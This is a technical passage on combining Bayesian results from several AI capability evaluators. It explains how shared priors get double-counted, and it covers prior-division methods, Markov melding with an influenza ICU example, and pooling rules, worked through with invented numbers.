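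| Evaluators | Mean, posteriors multiplied | Mean, prior counted once | Chance, posteriors multiplied | Chance, prior counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.466 | 0.520 | 30% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.465 | 0.564 | 20% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.581 | 12% | 99% |

A prior normally matters less as data accumulate, but here its influence never fades because each new batch of data adds another copy of it. With more independent tests, the product of the posteriors concentrates around 13/28, about 0.464, while the observed rate remains 0.6, so the analyst becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

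Extra copies of the prior pull the pooled result toward the values it favours. A prior that favours low capability can therefore hide a dangerous capability, while one that favours high capability can raise a false alarm. A default prior that peaks at 50% would pull both high and low results toward the middle.

Multiplying a flat prior by itself changes nothing on the scale where it is flat, but it can change the result on another scale. Analysts often express ability as the logit of the success rate φ, and a prior that is flat in φ has a hump on the logit scale, with density proportional to φ(1−φ). If two analysts multiply the same posteriors, one using success rates and the other using logits, they therefore get different answers. They agree if both divide out the prior, because the change of scale then enters the formula only once.

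### Two methods for splitting one dataset

Machine-learning researchers use the same arithmetic when a dataset is too big to analyse in one go. They split it into M parts, analyse each separately and combine the results. The two best-known ways to handle the prior are dividing it out afterwards and giving each part a fraction of it from the start.

The *Bayesian committee machine* removes the extra copies of the prior after combining the models. Volker Tresp developed it for Gaussian processes, a flexible method of fitting curves whose computing time rises with the cube of the number of data points. In *The Generalized Bayesian Committee Machine*, Tresp (2000) splits the data into M parts, trains a separate model on each, multiplies their predictive distributions and divides by the prior M−1 times. Tresp notes that the formula applies to any Bayesian estimator. The parts are only approximately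 independent in this setting, and the method works best when they are weakly correlated.

*Distributed Gaussian Processes* (2015) identifies the repeated division as the decisive difference between the committee machine and a plain product of experts. The difference is easiest to see when there are no data. If five evaluators start from a Beta(2,8) prior and cancel their tests, their posteriors all equal that prior. Multiplying them gives Beta(6,36), which has a mean of 0.14 and less than half the prior's standard deviation, although nobody has learned anything. The committee machine returns the prior unchanged. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Refined climatologies of future precipitation over High Mountain Asia* (2025) applies a version that also weights each model's contribution.

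When all the distributions are normal, the division becomes a subtraction of precisions (a precision is one over the variance):

1/σ² = Σ 1/σₘ² − (M−1)/σ₀²

The formula for the mean subtracts the prior's contribution in a similar way. Applying this shortcut to published means and standard deviations can give badly wrong results. For A and B, it gives a mean of 0.56 instead of the exact 0.51, and a 79% chance that φ exceeds 0.5 instead of the exact 56%. The Beta(2,8) prior is skewed, and a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation falls too steeply around 0.5, so dividing by it makes the result too high. *Distributed Gaussian Processes* warns that the committee machine can also fail when each part contains only a few data points, which is common in dangerous-capability evaluations.

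*Bayes and Big Data* (Scott, Blocker and colleagues, 2016) instead splits the prior in advance. Its method, consensus Monte Carlo, gives each of M computers the prior raised to the power 1/M, so that the M fractions multiply to exactly one copy. For A and B, the square root of Beta(2,8) is proportional to Beta(1.5,4.5). From that prior, A would reach Beta(13.5,12.5) and B would reach Beta(10.5,10.5), whose product is again Beta(23,22).

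Scott and colleagues combine the results by averaging random draws from each computer's posterior, which is exact only for normal distributions. One of their tests split 1,000 attempts, with a single success, among 100 computers. The method came close to the right answer with an adjusted prior of Beta(0.01,0.01) on each computer, but was seriously wrong with the full flat prior on each. When draws are averaged, each flat prior counts as two invented attempts, one of them successful, so a hundred copies change 1 success in 1,000 attempts into 101 in 1,200, or 8.4%. This failure matters for dangerous-capability evaluations because an evaluator would see rare successes when a capability is barely emerging. Scott and colleagues found that the adjustment matters less when the data are more informative.

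Gelman and Vehtari (2016), in *Consensus Monte Carlo using expectation propagation*, object that splitting the prior often leaves each part with too little of it. The separate estimates become noisy and can be too far apart to combine easily. Keeping the full prior in each part avoids this but requires a correction for overcounting.

Dividing out the extra copies of the prior afterwards suits separate organisations better. To raise the prior to the power 1/M instead, evaluators would have to know in advance how many of them will test the model, and each would publish a posterior that doesn't express its own view. If each evaluator uses the full prior, its report makes sense alone, and the analyst can correct for however many reports arrive.

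### When the evaluator did not really use the prior

This arithmetic assumes that each evaluator gave the prior its full weight. That assumption is safe when software computed the posterior from a stated prior, but much less safe for an expert's judgement. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) studies pairs of experts who only partly account for a common prior, when the person combining their forecasts doesn't know that prior. If both experts are perfect Bayesians, no combining method can guarantee a result close to the ideal answer, but if each gives the prior half its proper weight, some method gets almost exactly that answer.

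If two experts each give the prior half weight, multiplying their odds counts it once, as in consensus Monte Carlo with two computers. This gives the right answer without our having to know the prior. But people differ in how they weight the prior. In an experiment by Kong and colleagues, some participants ignored it, some followed Bayes's rule, and some reported only the prior.

Dividing by a prior that an evaluator ignored creates a new error. Suppose the prior is 0.1, and two evaluators each have evidence that multiplies the odds by nine, but both ignore the prior and report 0.9. The correct pooled probability is also 0.9, but dividing out the prior gives odds of 729:1, or a probability of about 0.999. The analyst therefore needs to know which prior each evaluator used, and separate organisations may well have used different ones.

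## Markov melding: joining evaluations that began from different priors

When evaluators start from different priors, there is no common p(φ) to divide out, so the formula for Markov combination no longer applies. The analyst has to remove each evaluator's prior and put back a single one. Goudie and colleagues developed *Markov melding* to do this. Its main idea comes from *Bayesian melding*, which Poole and Raftery published in 2000 for a slightly different problem, in which one analyst holds two priors on the same quantity, perhaps without noticing.

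### Two priors on one output

A population model f takes inputs x, such as birth and survival rates, and calculates an output φ = f(x), such as the number of whales alive today. A prior on the inputs therefore implies a prior on the output, called the *induced prior*, p*(φ). An analyst can estimate it by drawing many values of x from the input prior and running each through the model. The analyst may also have a *direct prior*, p(φ), based on other knowledge of the output, and the two priors may differ.

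Zhong, Goddard and Sutton (2015), in *Latent Bayesian melding for integrating individual and population models*, give an example from electricity use. A detailed model of one household's appliances implies a prior on the household's total consumption, while a national survey suggests another. Bayesian melding combines two such priors by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies them after raising each to a weight:

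p̃(φ) ∝ p*(φ)^α × p(φ)^(1−α)

Here p̃(φ) is the pooled prior and α is a number from 0 to 1. Setting α to 1 keeps only the induced prior, and setting it to 0 keeps only the direct one.

The analyst still needs a prior on the inputs that agrees with the pooled prior on the output. Poole and Raftery's answer is

p̃(x) ∝ p(x) × [p(f(x)) / p*(f(x))]^(1−α)

Many combinations of inputs can give the same output. For instance, high birth rates with low survival might produce the same number of whales as low birth rates with high survival. The correction in square brackets depends only on the output, so it multiplies the prior density of both combinations by the same factor. If the analyst thought one was twice as plausible as the other, it remains twice as plausible after the correction. The rest of the analysis is standard Bayesian analysis with p̃(x) as the prior.

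*Probabilistic projections of HIV prevalence using Bayesian melding* (2007) applies the method to an epidemic model. The direct prior expresses experts' limits on plausible prevalence. Pooling adds those limits and otherwise stays as close as possible to the prior that the inputs induce.

### The whales and the Borel paradox

Poole and Raftery's method replaced an earlier one, Bayesian synthesis, that had a serious flaw. *Inference from a Deterministic Population Dynamics Model for Bowhead Whales* (Raftery, Givens and Zeh, 1995) used Bayesian synthesis to combine information about both the inputs and the outputs of a whale model. The method first put this information into one joint distribution, ignoring the model, and then restricted that distribution to the combinations of inputs and outputs that the model allows.

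Wolpert (1995), in a published discussion of the paper, and Schweder and Hjort (1996), in *Bayesian Synthesis or Likelihood Synthesis*, objected that this last step runs into the *Borel paradox*. The allowed combinations form a curve or surface that has probability zero before the restriction, and conditioning on an event of probability zero has no unique answer. An analyst can get an answer by conditioning on a narrow band around the curve or surface and shrinking the band, but the result depends on the band's shape.

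The classic illustration uses a random point on a globe. If we learn that the point lies on the equator, every longitude is equally likely. If we learn that it lies on a particular meridian, the usual calculation makes it more likely to be near the equator than near the poles, although we might expect every part of that circle to be equally likely too. The results differ because a thin band around the equator has the same width everywhere, while a thin slice between two meridians narrows to nothing at the poles.

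The same thing happens with an invented herd of whales that once numbered exactly 1,000 and has since grown by an unknown factor x, so that its current size is φ = 1,000x. The analyst has a flat prior on x from 1 to 3 and a flat direct prior on φ from 1,000 to 3,000, which agree perfectly. If the analyst keeps only the combinations in which φ and 1,000x differ by at most 10 whales, every growth factor remains equally likely, and there is a 50% chance that the herd has more than doubled. A second analyst with the same evidence, who works with the logarithm of the population, would keep combinations that match to within 1%. That margin is 10 whales for a herd of 1,000 but 30 for a herd of 3,000, so this analyst keeps more combinations with high growth factors, and the chance that the herd has more than doubled rises to 62.5%.

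Pooling removes the discrepancy. A change of scale multiplies every probability density by the same conversion factor. Bayesian melding gives the two priors weights α and 1−α, which sum to one, so the pooled prior contains the factor once, as any single density should. When the model is invertible, Bayesian synthesis amounts to multiplying the two priors with a weight of one each, so the factor appears twice. For the invented herd, melding gives 50% on both scales.

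Schweder and Hjort doubted that careful use could rescue the original method. They thought the conditions that make the paradox harmless also remove the method's appeal, which was that analysts could ignore the model's constraints during the initial statistical analysis.

*Constructing a coherent joint prior while respecting biological realism* (Brandon, Breiwick and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes the Borel paradox from *prior incoherence*, which means having two different priors on one parameter. A standard Bayesian analysis avoids the paradox but can still be incoherent. In fisheries, this can happen when an analyst puts one prior on the size of the original stock and another on the fraction that remains.

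Analysts can also avoid incoherence by leaving one parameter without a prior and calculating it from the others. Brandon and colleagues studied whale and walrus assessments that do this for the survival rate of young animals. Some otherwise reasonable draws of the other parameters imply that the young survive better than adults, or even that more than 100% of them survive, so the analyst has to discard those draws and decide what to redraw. This decision mattered most when data were scarce. It affected the assessment of walruses off East Greenland, which used a single rough estimate of 1,000 animals, more than the bowhead assessment, which used ten abundance estimates made between 1978 and 2001.

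### One pooled prior for several submodels

Goudie and colleagues extend the idea from two priors within one model to several submodels, each with its own prior marginal on a shared φ. In the invented example, A again starts from Beta(2,8) and sees 12 successes in 20 attempts, so its posterior is still Beta(14,16). B again sees 9 successes in 15 attempts but now starts from Beta(4,4), which has a mean of 0.5, so its posterior is now Beta(13,10).

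The analyst first finds each submodel's prior marginal, which A and B have both stated. Dividing each posterior by its prior removes the prior and leaves the likelihood, which is φ¹²(1−φ)⁸ for A and φ⁹(1−φ)⁶ for B.

Next the analyst chooses a pooled prior. One option is logarithmic pooling with equal weights, which takes the square root of the product of the two priors and gives Beta(3,6), with a mean of 0.33. *A numerically stable algorithm for integrating Bayesian models using Markov melding* (2020) describes the pooled prior as representing previous knowledge of φ in the absence of other information, so it should not depend on the new test results. Multiplying the Beta(3,6) prior by both likelihoods gives Beta(24,20).

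For complete submodels, Goudie and colleagues call the exchange of one prior for another *marginal replacement*:

p_repl,m(φ, ψₘ, Yₘ) = [pₘ(φ, ψₘ, Yₘ) / pₘ(φ)] × p_pool(φ)

Every submodel now has the same prior marginal, so Markov combination applies again and gives the melded model:

p_meld(φ, ψ₁, …, ψ_M, Y₁, …, Y_M) = p_pool(φ) × ∏ [pₘ(φ, ψₘ, Yₘ) / pₘ(φ)]

M is the number of evaluators, m labels one of them, and the product runs over all M. φ is the link parameter, ψₘ stands for evaluator m's private parameters, and Yₘ is its data. pₘ(φ, ψₘ, Yₘ) is that evaluator's submodel, written as a joint distribution, and pₘ(φ) is the submodel's prior marginal of φ. p_pool(φ) is the pooled prior, and p_meld is the joint distribution of φ and all the evaluators' private parameters and data.

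An analyst who is interested only in φ can work with the posteriors:

p_meld(φ | Y₁, …, Y_M) ∝ p_pool(φ) × ∏ [pₘ(φ | Yₘ) / pₘ(φ)]

If all the prior marginals are identical and the analyst uses the same distribution as the pooled prior, Markov melding becomes the rule for a common prior, which divides out M−1 copies of that prior. The melded model also keeps Markov combination's assumption of conditional independence.

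Prior removal settles how many priors go into the result but not which one. For A and B, the same 35 attempts can lead to noticeably different conclusions:

| Pooled prior (invented example) | Melded posterior | Mean | Chance that φ exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's prior, Beta(2,8) | Beta(23,22) | 0.511 | 56% |
| Equal-weight compromise, Beta(3,6) | Beta(24,20) | 0.545 | 73% |
| B's prior, Beta(4,4) | Beta(25,18) | 0.581 | 86% |

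The division also fails wherever a prior is zero. If an evaluator's prior rules out success rates above 0.5, its posterior is zero there too, and dividing zero by zero cannot recover what the tests showed about that range. Evaluators who want others to use their results should therefore give every possible value of φ some prior probability.

### How marginal replacement changes a submodel

Marginal replacement leaves a submodel's conditional distribution given φ untouched:

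p_meld(ψₘ, Yₘ | φ) = pₘ(ψₘ, Yₘ | φ)

For example, an evaluator imagines 100 models, of which 20 have a certain capability and 80 lack it. It expects 15 of the 20 capable models and 8 of the other 80 to pass its test. The pooled prior raises the share of capable models from 20% to 40%, so the analyst doubles the capable group to 40, with 30 passes, and shrinks the other group to 60, with 6 passes. The pass rates within the groups are still 75% and 10%, so the new prior has not changed the evaluator's assumptions about how its test works.

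The evaluator's original prior has been replaced, which changes some of its other expectations. It expected 23 of the 100 models to pass, but the altered submodel implies 36. The prior on a private parameter can also shift if the submodel connects that parameter to φ. Markov combination preserves every submodel's prior, but melding generally can't, because evaluators who disagreed about φ cannot all keep their original priors in one joint model.

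Goudie and colleagues show that this is the smallest change that gives the submodel its new prior, if we measure change by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. The divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is the average of log(q/p), taken over q. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For any candidate q that might replace submodel pₘ, the divergence splits into two parts:

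D(q ‖ pₘ) = D(q(φ) ‖ pₘ(φ)) + average over φ of D(q(ψₘ, Yₘ | φ) ‖ pₘ(ψₘ, Yₘ | φ))

The average in the last term uses q(φ). Since q(φ) must equal the pooled prior, the first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The last term measures changes to the conditional distributions. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if those distributions stay the same. Marginal replacement leaves them unchanged. In the example of the 100 models, an analyst could also reach 40% capable models while altering the pass rates, but that would change part of the evaluator's work for no reason.

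The argument also works with q and pₘ exchanged. If the pooled prior puts all its probability on one value of φ, marginal replacement becomes ordinary conditioning on that value, so Goudie and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of Bayesian updating. The proof takes the pooled prior as given, so it doesn't help to choose one.

### Priors that nobody wrote down

A and B stated their priors on φ directly, but an evaluator with a more elaborate model may never have looked at what its other priors imply for φ. In an item response model, the AI model's ability θ and the tasks' typical difficulty d determine the success rate:

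φ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−d))

If the evaluator knows d, each success rate corresponds to exactly one ability, and converting a prior on θ into a prior on φ is straightforward. If d is also unknown, the function has no inverse, because an ability of 2 with a difficulty of 2 gives the same 50% success rate as an ability of −1 with a difficulty of −1.

Suppose this evaluator wants to avoid strong assumptions and gives θ and d independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Together, these priors imply a 76% probability that the success rate is either below 10% or above 90%, so the evaluator has made a strong assumption without intending to.

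An unnoticed prior like this could seriously mislead a dangerous-capability evaluation. If the AI model fails all ten attempts, the evaluator's posterior gives about a 73% probability that the true success rate is below 1%. With a flat prior on φ, the same ten failures would give only about 10%. An analyst who wrongly assumed the evaluator's prior was flat would leave the actual prior in the pooled result and treat the ten failures as much stronger evidence of a low success rate than they are.

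Published analyses contain similar priors. In the lapwing model that Goudie and colleagues used, the logit of a bird's yearly survival rate equals an intercept plus an effect of frost. The intercept has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10. When the frost term is zero, that prior implies an 83% probability that survival is below 10% or above 90%, so it is far from neutral. More than three decades of bird records can correct such a prior much more easily than ten attempts at a hacking task can.

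Goudie and colleagues handle a function without an inverse by temporarily adding a second quantity. The pair (φ, d) determines θ, so the evaluator can rewrite the joint prior on θ and d as one on φ and d, then integrate over d to get p(φ). Using θ as the second quantity gives the same p(φ), and Goudie and colleagues prove that this holds for any suitable choice. The Borel paradox therefore doesn't make the prior marginal ambiguous. The analyst can then replace it:

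p_repl(θ, d, Y) = p(θ, d, Y) × p_pool(φ(θ, d)) / p(φ(θ, d))

Like Poole and Raftery's formula, Markov melding applies the same correction to all combinations of ability and difficulty that give the same success rate. It therefore doesn't change the evaluator's view of whether a 50% success rate is more likely to come from a capable model on hard tasks or a weak model on easy ones.

In most realistic models, the evaluator cannot work out p(φ) by hand but can estimate it by simulation, repeatedly drawing abilities and difficulties from their priors and recording the success rate each time. An outsider who has only the posterior for φ cannot do this.

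### The influenza study

Goudie and colleagues' main example of joining submodels is about the severity of the A/H1N1 influenza pandemic in England, meaning the chance that an infection leads to hospital admission, intensive care or death. Severity is hard to measure because many infected people never see a doctor, and surveillance systems are more likely to record severe cases than mild ones.

The data had also become patchier over time. Presanis, Pebody and colleagues (2014) describe three waves of infection in *Synthesising evidence to estimate pandemic (2009) A/H1N1 influenza severity in 2009–2011*. Hospital surveillance covered 129 hospital trusts in the first two waves but only a sample of 23 in the third (autumn and winter of 2010–2011). For the third wave, however, they also had counts of patients with suspected pandemic influenza in every intensive care unit (ICU) in England.

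The ICU submodel uses those weekly counts, which run from December 2010 to February 2011 and separate children from adults. Each count gives the number of patients in intensive care on one day, but estimating severity requires total admissions, and a patient who stays for three weeks can appear in three counts. The submodel therefore treats each count as the result of daily admissions and lengths of stay. Its priors on length of stay centre on about 15 days for children and 9 for adults. Because the counts are of suspected cases, the submodel also uses laboratory swabs to estimate the share of patients who had the pandemic strain.

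The link parameter φ is the total number of confirmed admissions during those weeks, with one value for children and one for adults. The submodel calculates it by multiplying each day's expected admissions by that day's share of confirmed cases and adding up the results. Many different sets of daily values give the same total, so the function has no inverse.

The severity submodel reaches φ from the other direction. It starts with χ, the number of ICU admissions over the whole third wave. The weekly counts covered only part of the wave, so φ is a lower bound on χ, and the submodel connects them with

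φ ~ Binomial(χ, π_det)

where π_det is the probability that the counts capture an admission. It has a Beta(6,4) prior, with a mean of 0.6. Goudie and colleagues did not rebuild the full severity analysis by Presanis and colleagues, which draws on many other sources. They summarised its evidence as priors on χ, with medians of about 138 children and 2,230 adults. For φ, this implies roughly 80 children and 1,300 adults.

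The two submodels therefore had very different priors on φ. The severity submodel's was concentrated in a small range, while the ICU submodel's was extremely flat, partly because it allowed the logarithm of the first day's admission rate to be anything from 0 to 250. The upper limit corresponds to more than 10¹⁰⁸ patients a day. This implausible range is a by-product of a prior that the modellers chose for a different quantity. Despite their different widths, the two priors did not contradict each other, so the warning about strongly conflicting priors did not apply.

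Goudie and colleagues melded the submodels in seven ways. They used linear pooling, which averages the priors, and logarithmic pooling, each with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the ICU prior, and product-of-experts pooling, which multiplies the priors with all weights equal to one. With equal weights, the linear and product-of-experts priors looked similar and the logarithmic one was wider. One of the original priors was nearly flat, so multiplying by it changed almost nothing, and averaging with it added only a low probability density over a huge range. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights takes the square root of the other, concentrated prior, which makes a normal-shaped distribution about 40% wider.

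For adults, the choice of pooling rule and weight hardly changed the results because the evidence in the ICU counts outweighed the pooled prior. For children, the results also agreed fairly well, but with logarithmic pooling the weight had some effect on the upper end of the estimate. Melding also reduced uncertainty about admissions the most for children, to well below what the ICU submodel gave alone. Both findings make sense if the ICU counts, which included far fewer children than adults, provided less information about children.

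Presanis and colleagues originally joined the two analyses by summarising the ICU posterior as a normal distribution and treating it as data in the severity model. Goudie and colleagues show that this approximates melding with product-of-experts pooling, and the two methods gave similar answers here. Product-of-experts pooling restores every prior that the division removed. That did little harm when one of the priors was almost flat, but it would bring back the double counting if evaluators shared a Beta(2,8) prior.

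### From hospital counts to AI evaluations

The algebra of melding is the same whether φ counts patients or measures an AI model's success at computer intrusion. It requires that the evaluators mean the same φ, that their results are conditionally independent given φ, and that the analyst can find each prior marginal. The warning about unstated priors also applies to AI evaluations, since any evaluator who models abilities, difficulties or domains separately is likely to have one.

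AI evaluators also face a problem that the influenza study did not have. Two evaluators with separate ability scales could appear to disagree when they have only set the zero differently. Marginal replacement assumes that the priors differ in substance, so melding would compromise between priors that never conflicted. Goudie and colleagues also outline an alternative for priors that differ only because the submodels use different units, as if one team weighed in kilograms and another in pounds without recording which. It lines up the priors, matching median to median and so on, and treats them as the same belief. But this alternative would be just as wrong if one evaluator really did expect a more capable model. Aligning the scales through reference models is safer because it relies on test results.

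An ICU count and a capability test can both miss part of what they are meant to measure, but they can miss it in different ways. The binomial formula gives every admission the same chance, π_det, of being counted. Weak elicitation can affect some tasks more than others. For example, a token budget that is too small can make every long task fail while leaving the short ones unaffected, so an evaluator would need a different model of what its test misses. Goudie and colleagues could also inspect and simulate from both submodels, while an analyst pooling reports from separate AI evaluators may have only what the evaluators chose to publish.

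The results for adults were stable because there was a lot of data, so they don't show that the pooled prior will rarely matter for AI. A and B have only 35 attempts between them, and the probability that φ exceeds 0.5 could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, depending on whose prior the analyst puts back. With ten times as many attempts and the same success rate, either prior would give a probability above 99.9%.

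## Which prior to put back

After removing the evaluators' priors, the analyst has the evidence from all their tests but still needs one prior on φ. A *pooling rule* combines the evaluators' prior marginals p₁(φ), …, p_M(φ) into this pooled prior. Goudie and colleagues describe four rules and leave the analyst to judge which best represents prior knowledge of φ.

### Four rules, one set of results

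*Linear pooling* averages the priors, with weights wₘ that sum to one:

p_pool(φ) = Σ wₘ pₘ(φ)

*Logarithmic pooling*, the rule from Bayesian melding, extends to any number of priors and to weights that need not sum to one. Philosophers call it geometric pooling when they do:

p_pool(φ) ∝ ∏ pₘ(φ)^wₘ

*Product-of-experts pooling* is the logarithmic rule with every weight equal to one:

p_pool(φ) ∝ ∏ pₘ(φ)

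*Dictatorial pooling* adopts the prior of one evaluator, k, and ignores the rest. It suits cases where everyone accepts that evaluator as the authority on φ:

p_pool(φ) = pₖ(φ)

The rules give different results in an invented variant of the running example. A still starts from Beta(2,8), but B now starts from the flat prior, Beta(1,1). Together they again see 21 successes in 35 attempts, so the likelihood is φ²¹(1−φ)¹⁴.

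Product-of-experts pooling multiplies A's prior by a flat one, which leaves it unchanged at Beta(2,8), and the melded posterior is Beta(23,22). Logarithmic pooling with equal weights takes the square root of φ(1−φ)⁷, which gives a pooled prior of Beta(1.5,4.5) and a melded posterior of Beta(22.5,18.5). This reduces the effect of A's prior from eight extra attempts with one success to four extra attempts with half a success.

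Linear pooling takes more work because the test results change the weights. Under B's flat prior, every count from 0 to 35 successes was equally likely, so 21 successes had a probability of 1/36, or 2.8%. Under A's prior, the probability was 0.36%. The result was 7.7 times as likely under B's prior, so the weight on that prior rises from 50% to 88.5%. The posterior mean is 0.115 × 0.511 + 0.885 × 0.595, or about 0.585.

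| Pooling rule (invented example) | Pooled prior | Posterior mean | Chance that φ exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Beta(2,8) | 0.511 | 56% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | Beta(1.5,4.5) | 0.549 | 74% |
| Linear, equal weights | Half Beta(2,8), half Beta(1,1) | 0.585 | 84% |
| Dictatorial, B's prior | Beta(1,1) | 0.595 | 88% |

The rules differ much more when the priors disagree. Goudie and colleagues plot a case with two normal priors, centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each prior gives the range from 1 to 3 a probability of only 16%. Linear pooling keeps it at 16%, logarithmic pooling with equal weights raises it to 68%, and product-of-experts pooling raises it to 84%. Goudie and colleagues call product-of-experts pooling arguably the least intuitive of the rules because it makes the analyst confident of a range that both evaluators considered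 unlikely.

### How product-of-experts pooling cancels the division

Product-of-experts pooling simplifies the computation. Melding divides each posterior by its prior marginal pₘ(φ) and multiplies the results by the pooled prior. If the pooled prior is the product of all the pₘ(φ), it cancels every division, so the analyst never has to work out the prior marginals, which can be the hardest part of the calculation. But what remains is ∏ pₘ(φ | Yₘ), the product of the published posteriors, which still includes all M priors.

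With two identical Beta(2,8) priors, the product-of-experts prior is Beta(3,15), whose mean is 0.17 rather than 0.2. Adding the 35 attempts gives Beta(24,29), the same double-counted answer as multiplying A's and B's posteriors. Logarithmic pooling with weights of one half keeps the prior at Beta(2,8) and gives Beta(23,22), the answer a single analyst with all the data would reach. An analyst can therefore apply Markov melding correctly and still count a common prior twice by choosing product-of-experts pooling.

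Multiplying the priors can be legitimate. When Goudie and colleagues split the lapwing model in two, they deliberately gave each half a weaker normal prior on each shared parameter, with a variance of 200, so that the product of the two priors would have the original model's variance of 100. Evaluators who choose their priors separately have not adjusted them in this way.

### What the weights should add up to

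Whether multiplying priors is a mistake depends on where the priors came from. Suppose each evaluator started from a flat prior and then took in some information before testing. Write s(φ) for the contribution of information that all of them used, and eₘ(φ) for the contribution of information that only evaluator m had:

pₘ(φ) ∝ s(φ) × eₘ(φ)

Someone who knew everything would count each piece once and hold the prior s(φ) × ∏ eₘ(φ). Logarithmic pooling gives

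∏ pₘ(φ)^wₘ ∝ s(φ)^(w₁ + … + w_M) × ∏ eₘ(φ)^wₘ

If all the information was shared, only the shared term s matters, and its exponent is correct when the weights sum to one. If all of it was separate, only the separate terms eₘ matter, and each weight has to be one. If some was shared and some was separate, no set of weights satisfies both conditions, and the best choice lies between the two.

Outside evaluators are likely to read a developer's system card before they start, so it makes a good test case. Suppose the card reports one success in eight attempts at comparable tasks. A and B both start from a flat prior and update on the card, so each has a Beta(2,8) prior before testing begins. Those eight attempts are the only evidence either has, so the pooled prior should also be Beta(2,8). Giving each prior a weight of one half produces that result, while giving each a weight of one produces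 Beta(3,15), which counts the eight attempts as sixteen.

Now suppose there was no card, and A and B each ran a private pilot of eight attempts with one success. Both again hold Beta(2,8). This time there were sixteen separate attempts, so Beta(3,15) is the right prior, and weights of one half would discard half the evidence. A and B hold the same priors in both cases, so no formula that uses only the priors can give the right answer in both.

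The right answer in the earlier variant, where B's prior was flat, depends on the same question. If B knew nothing and A's prior summarised real tests, A's prior contains all the available information, and the product-of-experts answer of 0.511 is right. If both had read the same card and B judged it irrelevant to the new tasks, they disagree about shared information, and a compromise such as 0.549 makes more sense. If A's prior was only a software default, it contains no evidence about this AI model, so there is little reason to multiply it by anything.

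Partial overlap is probably the usual case. Suppose A and B both read the card, and each also ran a pilot of four attempts. A saw two successes and B saw none, so A's prior is Beta(4,10) and B's is Beta(2,12). Altogether there were sixteen attempts with three successes, so the ideal pooled prior is Beta(4,14).

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, derive a weight for situations like this. For k interchangeable experts whose information has correlation ρ, each expert's weight is

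w = 1 / ((k−1)ρ + 1)

The weight falls from one when ρ is zero to 1/k when ρ is one, at which point the k weights sum to one. It was derived for forecasts of yes-or-no events on a transformed scale, so applying it to priors is an extrapolation. Here, 8 of each evaluator's 12 attempts came from the card. Using that two-thirds share as ρ gives a weight of 0.6.

| How the priors are pooled (invented example) | Pooled prior | Attempts it represents | Mean after 21 successes in 35 |
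|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1 | Beta(5,21) | 24 | 0.426 |
| Weights of 0.6 | Beta(3.4,13) | 14.4 | 0.475 |
| Weights of 0.5 | Beta(3,11) | 12 | 0.490 |
| Card counted once, pilots in full | Beta(4,14) | 16 | 0.472 |

The intermediate weight comes close to the ideal answer, but it still gives the card too much influence relative to the pilots. An analyst can do better by multiplying the two priors and dividing once by the card's contribution, φ(1−φ)⁷, as with a common prior, which gives exactly Beta(4,14). This requires A and B to report what they took from the card and how they used it.

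Tammet and colleagues found the same limitation in simulations of yes-or-no questions. When each of two sources saw one shared observation and one private one, the best common weight was 0.6. A bettor using that weight still had a growth rate 0.044 bits per round lower than one who knew the correct probability, because the right adjustment depended on what the sources had observed in that round, which a fixed weight cannot reflect.

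If the weights sum to more than one, the pooled prior depends on the scale used for the densities, as a product of posteriors does. Multiplying A's and B's priors as densities on the logit scale gives the equivalent of Beta(3,9), while multiplying them on the probability scale gives Beta(2,8). The logit scale therefore adds one success and one failure, which barely matters with two evaluators, but with twenty flat priors it would add nineteen of each.

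### Pooling before or after the data

The best-known argument for logarithmic pooling is based on a property called *external Bayesianity*. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if, when everyone learns the same new evidence, pooling before updating gives the same result as updating before pooling. Genest characterised the rules with this property in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984).

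Suppose A, with its Beta(2,8) prior, and B, with its flat prior, each analyse all 35 attempts. A's posterior is Beta(23,22) and B's is Beta(22,15). Equal-weight logarithmic pooling of these posteriors gives Beta(22.5,18.5), the same distribution as pooling the priors first. Equal-weight linear pooling gives a mean of 0.553, whereas pooling the priors first gave 0.585. Product-of-experts pooling gives a mean of 0.550 instead of 0.511, because it counts all 35 attempts twice.

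Every posterior contains the same likelihood L(φ), so pooling the posteriors logarithmically raises L(φ) to the sum of the weights. This leaves L(φ) unchanged only if the weights sum to one, in which case pooling before or after updating gives the same result. This property is attractive because the order has nothing to do with the AI model. With fixed-weight linear pooling, an analyst who preferred a lower estimate could get one by pooling after updating.

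Goudie and colleagues point out that external Bayesianity assumes common evidence, while melding combines evaluators who hold different data. Pooling A's and B's own posteriors with weights of one half would count each evaluator's tests at half strength. External Bayesianity does apply if we imagine every evaluator reanalysing all the results with its own prior, as in the calculation above. Melding with logarithmic pooling is then a consistent compromise between those reanalyses.

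A defender of linear pooling can also object to the fixed weights, because B's prior predicted the results much better than A's and perhaps should count for more afterwards. If the analyst updates the linear weights from 50% each to 11.5% for A and 88.5% for B, pooling gives 0.585 whether it is done before or after updating on the results. Changing the weights this way is reasonable if the priors are rival hypotheses and the analyst thinks one of them is right. It is less reasonable if each prior reflects part of the available information, since linear pooling then nearly discards A's part after one surprising result.

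Another weakness of logarithmic pooling, shared with product-of-experts pooling, is that if one evaluator gives some value of φ zero probability, so does the pooled prior, however small that evaluator's weight. Linear pooling avoids this because its pooled prior gives a value zero probability only if every evaluator does.

### Geometric pooling in formal epistemology

Philosophers have debated the same rules as general ways for a group to combine its members' probabilities into one. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) distinguish procedural justifications, which require the group's opinion to represent its members fairly, from epistemic ones, which require it to make good use of their evidence. They argue that linear pooling can be justified only procedurally, and that epistemic considerations favour geometric pooling when the members' opinions rest on shared information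 and multiplicative pooling, with weights of one, when they rest on private information. The s and eₘ terms produce the same division.

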